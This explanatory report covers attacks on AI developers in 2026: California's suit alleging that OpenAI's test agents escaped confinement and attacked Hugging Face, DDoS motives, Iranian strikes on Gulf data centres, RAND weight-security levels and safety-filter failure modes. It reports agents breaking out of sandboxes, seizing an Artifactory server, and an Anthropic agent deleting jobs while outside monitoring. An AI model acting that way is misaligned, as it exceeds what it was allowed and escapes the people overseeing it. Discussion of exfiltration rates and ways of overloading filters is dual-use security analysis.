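It is unclear how existing law applies. Schneier asked why nobody had charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the attack with the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that disabled thousands of computers. A court convicted the student, although he had not meant to cause damage. The comparison is a good one, with the important difference that the student deliberately sent his program to other people's computers, while OpenAI ran its agents in an environment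 designed to keep them from reaching such computers. A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI intended the access, or that a company is responsible for what its agents do on their own. Schneier also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

Other developers besides OpenAI have this problem. Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems broke into places where they should not have been, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

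### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. On 29 September, a public-interest legal nonprofit had already filed a suit over the same attack, as Atkins (2026) reported for Law360 in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

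The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims against OpenAI. It alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them with too little supervision, in an environment with flaws the models could exploit.

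Much of the argument will probably concern what OpenAI knew. Its own report helps the state by showing that employees saw agents escape their restrictions about six weeks before the attack, and that the company resumed testing two days after finding a serious compromise. The report also helps OpenAI, because it describes repairs made before the tests resumed and says that key managers did not know the full story. The complaint's introduction says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But in OpenAI's account, an alert on its own systems led it to the connection, and it then told Hugging Face.

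The most widely reported allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents, though the two figures may not use the same definition. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been no more serious than an agent opening a website it should not have reached. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could therefore wrongly suggest that there were 80 similar attacks.

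Several of the other incidents alleged in the complaint involve outside organisations, including the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a library of shared software. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. It also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The state alleges that OpenAI's systems detected the agent within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours until people stepped in.

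California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Press accounts differ on what the company handed over. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (YAC News, 2026) says OpenAI answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a passage of the complaint that mentions blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The two descriptions may refer to different requests.

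OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His statement did not address the figure of 80 or the allegation that OpenAI had withheld documents. OpenAI may look less careless because other developers have the same problem, but their experience also supports the state's argument that such incidents are foreseeable.

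The state wants a court order that would force OpenAI to change its testing, and it wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is a tiny sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the state persuaded the court to count every person OpenAI had misled, but the order to change its testing would probably matter more. As of 17 November 2026, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

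## Why attackers choose AI developers

Anonymous Sudan gave several reasons for attacking OpenAI, while whoever attacked DeepSeek gave none. In 2026, Iran's armed forces openly threatened data centres built for AI. Some attackers clearly want money, attention or a copy of a model. There is much less evidence that anyone has attacked an AI company to help a competitor or because they oppose AI.

### The case for no special motive

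Attacks on AI companies may need no special explanation, because every large web service attracts attacks. Cloudflare (2026) counted 47.1 million DDoS attacks in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024. In the first half of 2026, it blocked about 5,343 network-layer attacks an hour. A group looking for a famous website to attack could easily pick ChatGPT without having any opinion about AI.

If this explanation is right, people who attack AI companies should also attack banks, newspapers and shops. The best-documented attackers did have other targets. Anonymous Sudan attacked CNN and PayPal shortly before OpenAI, and RapperBot had about 18,000 victims in roughly four months. The 347% rise that Cloudflare reported in September 2025 might count against the explanation, but only if other services of similar size had no such spikes, and Cloudflare did not publish that comparison.

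The explanation is much weaker for attacks that do not aim to cause an outage. These attacks can target things that a bank or newspaper would not have, such as a language model to copy or the information that OpenAI's agents sought about their test.

### Publicity and protest

An outage at ChatGPT is good publicity for anyone who sells DDoS attacks. Millions of users notice it, journalists report it within hours, and potential customers learn that the seller can disrupt a well-defended company. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the FBI's complaint described Anonymous Sudan's high-profile attacks as, in effect, commercials for its DDoS-for-hire service. The group's sales message of 12 November 2023, a few days after it claimed responsibility for the ChatGPT outages, fits this description.

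But the group also behaved in ways that are hard to explain as marketing. In December 2023 it demanded changes to ChatGPT's answers and the dismissal of an OpenAI manager, neither of which would have earned it anything. On 7 October 2023, while Hamas was firing rockets at Israel, the group announced an attack on apps that warn Israelis of incoming rockets. It also attacked the websites of the FBI and the US State Department. By contrast, RapperBot's operators, who worked for money, avoided targets that would bring trouble without income.

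The brothers accused of running Anonymous Sudan could have had both political and commercial motives. A political cause brought them subscribers and press coverage, and some of the people who noticed them were potential customers. Radware's *Retaliatory Hacktivist DDoS Activity Following Operation Epic Fury/Roaring Lion* (2026) describes another group, Keymous+, which is probably based in Algeria, as a mixture of ideological hacktivism and commercial cybercrime.

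### What an attack costs and who gains from it

Anonymous Sudan charged $150 a day for up to 100 attacks, or $700 for a week. It also advertised a "Limited Internet Shutdown Package" that would cut off internet providers in a chosen country for $500 an hour. Distributors later rented out parts of the Aisuru botnet for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

These prices are tiny beside a large AI company's revenue. By the end of 2023, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. If it arrived evenly, 90 minutes would bring in:

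$2,000,000,000 ÷ 525,600 minutes × 90 minutes ≈ $342,000

That is nearly 2,300 times the price of a day's rental. But it is an upper limit on the sales OpenAI could have missed during a 90-minute outage, not an estimate of what it lost. ChatGPT subscribers pay the same monthly fee whether or not the service is up. API customers pay for what they use, so OpenAI earned nothing from requests it could not answer, but many of those customers would have sent the same requests later in the day.

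The ceiling does not include losses after the outage. If 1,450 annoyed subscribers had cancelled a $20 monthly plan a year earlier than they otherwise would have, OpenAI would have lost $348,000, slightly more than its revenue for the whole 90 minutes. OpenAI also had to pay engineers to deal with the problem.

The accused brothers allegedly ran the tool themselves, so rather than paying $150 to attack OpenAI, they paid the tool's running costs and gave up some capacity they could have rented out. Nobody has shown that a customer could have brought down ChatGPT for $150.

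More importantly, an attacker does not receive the money that a victim loses. One way to get some of it is extortion. If a day's rental is the only cost, an extortionist breaks even when:

chance of payment = cost of the attack ÷ ransom demanded

For a demand of $10,000, that chance is $150 ÷ $10,000, or 1.5%. For the $1 million that Anonymous Sudan demanded from Microsoft, it is 0.015%. The formula leaves out the risk of prison and the possibility that the victim's defences hold, but it helps explain why people keep trying even though most victims refuse. Prosecutors allege that the Omer brothers extorted some of their victims, and extortionists were RapperBot's most profitable customers.

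Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek mentioned a ransom demand in its notices about the attacks. A company might keep such a demand quiet, especially if it paid. But a chatbot with monthly subscribers is a worse target for extortion than a gambling site, which loses bets every minute it is offline. That may be why gambling companies feature heavily in the RapperBot case.

### Commercial advantage and theft

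A competitor could gain a lot from a well-timed outage. When R1 came out, millions of people were trying DeepSeek for the first time, and the company had to restrict new registrations. Anyone who could not get in had several other chatbots to try. Renting a botnet would have cost far less than an advertising campaign, and the seller would have asked few questions. Competitors were the most common suspects among Cloudflare customers who thought they knew who had attacked them.

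There is no published evidence that a competitor paid for any attack on an AI company. For a large developer, the risk of doing so would far outweigh the benefit, because its managers could face criminal charges over a few days of extra sign-ups. A small company or an individual investor would have less to lose, but that is speculation too.

The evidence for a commercial motive is much stronger for distillation, although the American developers who allege it have not published their logs. Distillation has an obvious benefit for competitors because it makes a model cheaper to train, and that benefit doesn't depend on customers switching during an outage.

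Computing power is itself worth stealing. Cloudflare describes intruders who break into a company's cloud account and start hundreds of machines with graphics processors within minutes, most often to mine cryptocurrency at the account owner's expense. AI models run on the same kind of processor, so accounts with permission to use many of these processors are valuable to thieves. But the usual victims are cloud customers of all kinds, and a stolen API key likewise costs the customer more than the developer.

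Cloudflare also argues that AI systems will attract thieves because users type source code, financial details and personal information into them. A successful intruder could take many companies' secrets from one place. This forecast is sensible, though it doesn't describe past attacks. The database that DeepSeek left open in 2025 shows how much such a thief could find.

### Hacktivist claims after the strikes on Iran

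The United States and Israel began a large military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Less than nine hours later, a group called Hider Nex claimed the first retaliatory DDoS attack, on the Israeli telecommunications company Bezeq. By the end of 2 March, Radware, which sells DDoS protection, had counted 149 claimed attacks by 12 groups on 110 organisations in 16 countries.

Radware took the claims from Telegram and used reports from Check Host, the website-testing service that Anonymous Sudan also cited, to check targets and times and remove duplicates. It did not treat a failed test as proof of damage, so the 149 claims are only announcements of attacks, and nobody knows how many disrupted anything.

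Not all of the 149 claims were a response to the war. Only 107 concerned the Middle East. Another 34 concerned Europe, where the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) made almost three quarters of the claims and Denmark was the main target. Radware regarded the European activity as fairly routine. If that is right, Cloudflare overstated the reaction to the strikes by at least a quarter when it later presented all 149 claims as part of it.

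AI developers do not seem to have been important targets. Government bodies made up 47.8% of the targets, financial companies 11.9% and telecommunications companies 6.7%. Only eight of the 149 claims concerned organisations outside the Middle East and Europe, so hacktivists probably made few claims against the headquarters of American AI companies in those three days.

Radware mentions one possible exception. On 1 March a pro-Iranian group, the Conquerors Electronic Army, claimed an attack on Terminal X, which Radware describes as an AI platform for investment managers. But Radware also says the target was in Israel and that the group was attacking Israeli shops and financial companies. A large Israeli online clothing shop is also called Terminal X, so Radware may have confused the two. Even if Radware's description is correct, Terminal X sells a financial tool and does not develop leading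 AI models. Radware did not publish a full list of targets, so it may have recorded attacks on other AI companies without naming them.

Other observers also saw a lot of activity but little sign of serious damage. Sophos' *Increased Cyber Risk Amid U.S.-Israel-Iran Escalation* (2026), an advisory from a security company, describes a surge in hacktivism but "not an escalation in risk". Cloudflare's measurements suggest claims are a poor guide to traffic. Government ranked only 29th among industries by hostile HTTP requests in the first quarter of 2026, which included the first month of the war, and rose to ninth in the second quarter.

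Iran retaliated with drones and missiles, but its own hackers were quieter than many people had expected. ThaiCERT's *Cyber Tensions Rise as Hacktivist Activity Surges Following Iran Strikes* (2026) reported on 4 March that state units had not yet begun large-scale cyber retaliation, possibly because the war had disrupted Iran's internet access and damaged its command systems.

### Damage to data centres in the Gulf

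On 1 March, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 am Pacific time. The impact caused sparks and a fire, and the fire department cut the power, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. AWS did not say at first what the objects were or who had sent them.

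Two days later, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had also damaged its infrastructure, according to a notice quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). The company expected a slow recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

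The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre. In September, Reuters reported that AWS's services in the region were still disrupted, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. A DDoS attack almost never causes damage lasting six months, because the servers still work when the traffic stops.

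Reuters also reported a second disruption in Bahrain later in March and linked it to drone activity, according to The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Fewer details of this one are public. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported on 24 March that AWS had not listed it as a new event and had last updated its status page three weeks earlier.

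These data centres served many kinds of customers, and AWS's notices do not indicate that they were used mainly for AI. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS. However, Claude was not necessarily running in the damaged buildings, and the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

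### Threats to AI companies and Stargate UAE

On 31 March, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, threatened 18 companies by name. The IRGC called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. It said it would treat them as military targets from 8 pm the next day and told their employees to stay away from work.

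The 18 companies the IRGC named included Google, Meta and Microsoft, which develop AI models, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that many developers use. They also included JP Morgan, Boeing and General Electric, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The IRGC's stated complaint was about AI, but some of its choices are easier to explain if it was picking famous American companies.

Iran then claimed to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Ata and Hilotin reported in *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre* that the city's government dismissed the claim as "fake news". A day after its denial, the government confirmed that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and no damage to a data centre has been confirmed.

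The clearest threat to an AI site came in an early April video in which a spokesman for Iran's military command promised to retaliate if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. He threatened Israel's energy and technology infrastructure, as well as companies in the region with American shareholders. The video then showed satellite pictures of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing complex under construction in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is a partner in the project, along with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati AI company G42.

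There appears to be no public report of a strike on the site, but the threat may still have affected the project. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Four people told Reuters that the UAE would now probably spread the campus over several locations instead of using a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. The sources spoke anonymously, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

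The site's location gives Iran a second reason to threaten it. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. The pictures in the video show that Iran had noticed the computing complex, but any building so close to the base would have been in danger.

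Iran repeated the threat in the autumn. *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), an interview on Iran's state-run English channel PressTV, carried a warning from Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the country's Supreme National Security Council. In November he told CNN that attacks on data centres could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) in Newsweek. He did not name a site or say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. Iran and the United States had agreed to a ceasefire in June, but it soon broke down, and American forces still struck Iranian targets occasionally.

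### Iran's reasons

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at a British defence think tank, judges it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE data centres on purpose. Iran had struck other targets in the Gulf fairly accurately, and a data centre is large enough for its drones to hit. The IRGC also told Iranian state media that it wanted to find out what part the facilities played in supporting enemy forces. The two researchers suggest three possible reasons, which could all be true at once:

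- Damage to data centres makes the Gulf look less safe for investors and hurts American technology companies, which have driven much of the growth in the US stock market.
- Armed forces use commercial cloud services, so a strike might weaken them or reveal what they depend on.
- Ordinary people notice the war when they can't pay for things or reach their bank.

The military reason is the weakest of these explanations for the strikes. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings, so Iran could not have been confident of a military effect. Cloud companies don't publish their customers' locations, and they can move work between countries. This uncertainty also makes the strikes hard to justify legally, because an attacker must distinguish military from civilian targets and weigh the expected military benefit against the harm to civilians.

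The economic reason has more support. Rezaei told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy" was now within Iran's reach, which closely matches RUSI's argument. But he made this threat in November, eight months after the strikes, and he may have been describing a reason to attack data centres that Iran recognised only after seeing the reaction to the first attacks.

Rezaei's prediction of a crisis worse than 1929 is not credible on the available evidence. Stephen (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, notes that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do so much damage, and cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the United States will have around half of the world's data centre market by 2030. Strikes in the Gulf would therefore leave most American capacity intact. They could do more harm to the Gulf states, which are spending heavily on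 AI to reduce their dependence on oil. The threat can still be useful to Iran if it makes investors nervous and an American attack politically riskier.

Iran's strikes are good evidence that a state will attack the infrastructure AI companies rely on, but they are not evidence that states were behind the earlier DDoS attacks. The size of an attack is now a poor clue to who ordered it, because Cloudflare says botnets such as Aisuru let moderately capable attackers launch floods that once required a state's resources. This weakens the argument, made by some Chinese analysts, that the attacks on DeepSeek and X were too large for an ordinary criminal.

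### Hostility to AI itself

Some people might attack an AI company to slow or stop the technology. They may believe that it will take their jobs, raise their electricity bills or endanger everyone, and a public failure of a well-known model would draw attention to their cause. Opposition to AI is common enough to produce a few attackers. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). After Rezaei's interview, some social media users jokingly suggested data centres near their own homes as targets.

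However, voting for a restriction is a lawful alternative to an attack, and the jokes had no known connection with Iran or with any attack. None of the attackers in the main cases expressed a general objection to AI. Anonymous Sudan and the IRGC objected to who controlled the technology and how they used it, and both complained that their enemies used AI to kill people. Anonymous Sudan also demanded that OpenAI change what ChatGPT wrote, which makes sense only if the group expected ChatGPT to continue.

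### The motives compared

The table gives the case that best fits each explanation. A dash means that the attacker has not stated a motive publicly.

| Explanation | Best case | Attacker's stated motive | Independent evidence | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | OpenAI, November 2023 | Support for Palestinians and opposition to the United States | FBI complaint that attacks advertised a hire service | Sincere protest |
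| Political protest | OpenAI, threats of December 2023 | Change ChatGPT and dismiss a manager | Demands specific to OpenAI, but no confirmed attack | Publicity |
| State rivalry | AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Learn how the sites supported enemy forces | AWS's notices and RUSI's analysis | Wider campaign against Gulf states |
| Extortion | RapperBot's attack on DeepSeek, January 2025 | — | Extortionists among the botnet's best customers | A customer with another motive |
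| Sabotage by a competitor | DeepSeek, January 2025 | — | None published | Extortion, politics or a test of the botnet |
| Theft of models or computing | Distillation and stolen keys, 2024 to 2026 | — | Providers' accounts of their logs; Microsoft's lawsuit | Legitimate use or resale for some of the traffic |
| Hostility to AI | OpenAI, November 2023 | Opposition to military use of AI | None of opposition to AI in general | Opposition to Israel and the United States |
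| No special motive | Generative AI companies, late 2025 | — | Attacks on many other industries at the same time | A campaign against AI that nobody has claimed |

The evidence for theft as a motive is the broadest because several companies have reported it independently and the thief's benefit is obvious. Responsibility for the Gulf strikes is in little doubt, but the reason for choosing data centres is still partly a guess. The evidence for publicity as a motive comes mainly from an FBI allegation against one group. Extortion is a well-documented use of botnets, but it has not been documented as the reason for any particular attack on an AI developer.

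For DeepSeek, almost every motive in the table remains possible, because no public record shows who ordered the attacks.

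## What these attacks imply for the security of frontier AI systems

A successful flood is very weak evidence that anyone could steal a model's weights. To flood a chatbot, an attacker only has to reach its public website or API and send more traffic than it can handle. A thief has to break into systems that aren't open to the public and copy out a very large file before anybody stops the transfer. The two attacks require different skills and face different defences. A flood could still help a thief, though, or have the same cause as a break-in.

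The size of the file helps the defenders. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by an American research organisation, puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes. If a thief has to send them over a network, the theft takes:

time = size of the weights ÷ outbound speed

Two terabytes of model weights would take 27 minutes to transfer at 10 Gbps and 185 days at 1 Mbps. A 1 Mbps limit would not slow a server that produces 1 million tokens a minute, because at about 4 bytes per token it sends out roughly 0.5 Mbps of text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

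A limit on each server is less useful if the thief controls many servers. With 1,000 of them, the 185 days shrink to about four and a half hours. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they would fail and badly hamper legitimate work.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including government experts and security staff from leading AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance, according to RAND's summary.

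RAND then defined five security levels, each named for the attacker it should stop. The attackers' resources in the table come from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that reproduces the definitions.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
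| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outbound data, four independent layers |
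| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Insiders have far less money than a crime group but already have access, so RAND put them in the third row. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about the top levels, with opinions ranging from the view that SL3 controls would stop everyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND calls its lists of controls a rough guide, and a company that has implemented every control on the SL3 list may still be unable to stop a crime group.

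The framework covers the theft of weights and explicitly leaves out availability. None of its 38 attack methods is a denial-of-service flood. One is distillation, which American developers accuse several Chinese companies of using. At SL5, security takes strong priority over availability. For example, if a critical system on the isolated network fails, engineers cannot connect an outside device to find the fault, even if the service stays down longer.

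RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes what an SL5 service might look like. It would have fixed software, limited connections to the outside, and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND recommends such centres for national security and emergency response, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses. A public chatbot has to answer millions of strangers over the internet, which makes it easier to flood and harder to protect at this level.

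Algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, are also valuable secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to them. Someone can reveal an insight in a short conversation, so limiting outbound data does little to protect it. The intruder who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 may have learned something valuable without accessing the weights.

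### Where a botnet customer and a state service fall

A customer of a DDoS-for-hire service belongs at or near the bottom of RAND's scale. Anonymous Sudan rented out its tool for $700 a week, within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker, and customers needed no knowledge of security. Someone who paid several thousand dollars for part of the Aisuru botnet would have spent as much as RAND's professional hacker, but on traffic, which does not give access to a secured system. The man charged with running RapperBot had more skill and his own infrastructure, so he fits the second category better than the first. Nothing in the published case suggests he could have broken into an AI developer's systems.

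A state intelligence service belongs in one of the top two categories, depending on how high a priority it places on stealing the weights. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A top-priority operation can have a budget up to a million times an amateur's. An intelligence service could also rent a botnet for $700, and the victim would see the same traffic as if any other customer had rented it.

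AI may be making these categories less reliable. Anthropic argues in its September 2026 report on misuse that AI lets attackers work faster and pursue more targets with fewer resources. If so, a person with $10,000 may soon be able to do what RAND thought would take ten people and $1 million. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for such attacks (Pacifici, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*). Several of these companies sell security products or AI models, so they stood to gain from the warning.

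The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not fit any of the categories well. They had no budget of their own, and nobody had ordered the attack. From OpenAI's point of view, they most resembled insiders, because they started on its network.

### Where developers stand

In 2024, RAND listed measures that leading developers should take first, such as keeping fewer copies of the model weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to test the defences. It found that none was widely used, though all were feasible within a year. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for SL3 and estimates that a company could implement them in six to twelve months.

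The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that this assessment came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". She said stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow research.

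Anthropic's statements support this assessment. The company says in its August 2026 Risk Report that its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic adds that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. This admission is more convincing than the anonymous sources because a company has little reason to understate its security.

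The clearest gap between ASL-3 and RAND's third security level (SL3) is that ASL-3 excludes some insiders from the threats it covers. SL3 should stop insiders, including a senior member of the research team. Anthropic originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but in May 2025 it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It counts people as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can ask for temporary access. That could cover many people, especially if it includes employees of the cloud companies that run the machines.

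Outsiders can't check much of the security of frontier AI systems. Anthropic's report lists ten controls on its model weights, including limits on outbound data and two-person approval for access. Anthropic withholds its caveats about six of the ten and doesn't say which six.

### A flood as cover for a break-in

Attackers have probably used denial-of-service attacks as cover for other crimes against companies outside the AI industry. Brian Krebs reported that thieves took about $900,000 from a California construction company's bank account on Christmas Eve 2012 while a DDoS attack disrupted the bank's website. Sony told US lawmakers in 2011 that denial-of-service attacks may have made it harder to notice an intruder in its PlayStation Network. It did not know whether the same people were responsible for the attacks and the intrusion.

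There is no comparable public case at an AI developer. The closest is DeepSeek's, where mass password guessing began during the hour in January 2025 when the HTTP floods peaked. But the attempts targeted users' accounts, and XLab did not report that any succeeded. Different people may also have been responsible for the floods and the password guessing, since news that a famous service is struggling attracts other attackers.

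In two of the 2026 incidents, a disruption exposed a problem instead of hiding it. When OpenAI's agents overloaded Artifactory in early July, the investigation revealed that they had taken control of it. At Anthropic, an AI agent deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, the agent was running without permission checks and outside the company's monitoring, and staff found out only because the jobs disappeared. Because outages draw attention, a careful thief would avoid causing one.

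A flood probably makes a break-in somewhat easier at a company where the same few people handle both. It affects automatic controls less. Anthropic's computing clusters, for instance, now block outbound traffic by default, and they will keep doing so while engineers are busy with a flood.

### What weak flood defences reveal

A company that neglects its defences against denial-of-service attacks may neglect other defences too, but DeepSeek is weak evidence for this. It ran short of capacity and left a database open in the same month. Its sudden growth could explain the shortage, though, and leaving the database open was a basic mistake unrelated to capacity.

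How much an outage reveals depends on how much more often it happens to companies with poor internal security. Suppose that half of all developers have poor security, and that in a given year 60% of them suffer a serious outage, compared with 50% of the others. After an outage, the chance that a developer has poor security is:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 55%

The outage has raised the estimate only from 50% to 55%. Suppose that 30% of developers with poor security leave a database open in a given year, compared with 3% of the others. By the same calculation, an open database raises the estimate from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast is realistic because well-run services also have outages but rarely leave a database without a password.

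Good flood protection is also weak evidence that a developer's other security is good. OpenAI's products, for example, stayed up during the weekend when its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A developer can buy flood protection from a CDN within days, but it cannot buy careful staff or a well-designed internal network in the same way. RAND warns that investment against one type of theft does not make up for gaps elsewhere, and the same must be true of investment against floods.

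### Shared suppliers

Shared suppliers are the best-supported link between outages and deeper compromise. One fault at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services in November 2025. Claude and Grok may have failed on 3 September 2026 because both depended on a single company's data centres.

A customer who pays for two AI services as a precaution may get much less protection than expected. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down together for:

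1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year

If two services are each down 1% of the time and a shared supplier causes half of that downtime, both will be down together at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. That is 50 times as long as if their outages were independent.

Suppliers can also expose secrets. OpenAI lost some customer data through Mixpanel in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw in a shared platform to get an API key for several models, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most powerful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route was open for several weeks and that Anthropic closed it within a day of finding out. The contractors did not reach any model weights or customer data.

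Anthropic expects the problem to grow, because it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security is uneven. Software is also a concern, because the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could plausibly attack a developer through the open-source software it uses.

Protection against floods can give a supplier more access. To tell an HTTP flood from real visitors, a CDN usually has to decrypt the requests, which for a chatbot include users' conversations. An intruder at the CDN might then be able to read those conversations, but would not get the model's weights, which the CDN never handles. For most developers, the gain in reliability justifies the loss of confidentiality.

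### Overloaded filters and monitors

AI developers run safety filters that check requests and answers for harmful content, such as help with weapons or hacking. These filters are often models themselves, so they need computing power and could in principle be overloaded. If that happens, a system designed to fail closed does not answer requests the filter cannot check, while one designed to fail open lets them through unchecked.

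In November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot detection stopped traffic on the newer version of its software but let traffic through with wrong scores on the older one. Overload did not cause the fault. Customers on the older version may have preferred wrong scores to an outage, but a safety filter that failed in the same way would be dangerous.

Failing closed, which means refusing requests when the safety filter is unavailable, is the safer choice for a powerful model. But it makes a flood of requests more effective, because an attacker who overloads the filter also takes down the service. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the filters spare capacity and rejecting surplus requests before they reach the model. The developer could also fail closed only for the most dangerous subjects or the most capable models.

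Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a filter that monitors models during security tests. When the filter flags an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic does not say in the post what happens to the task if the filter stops responding.

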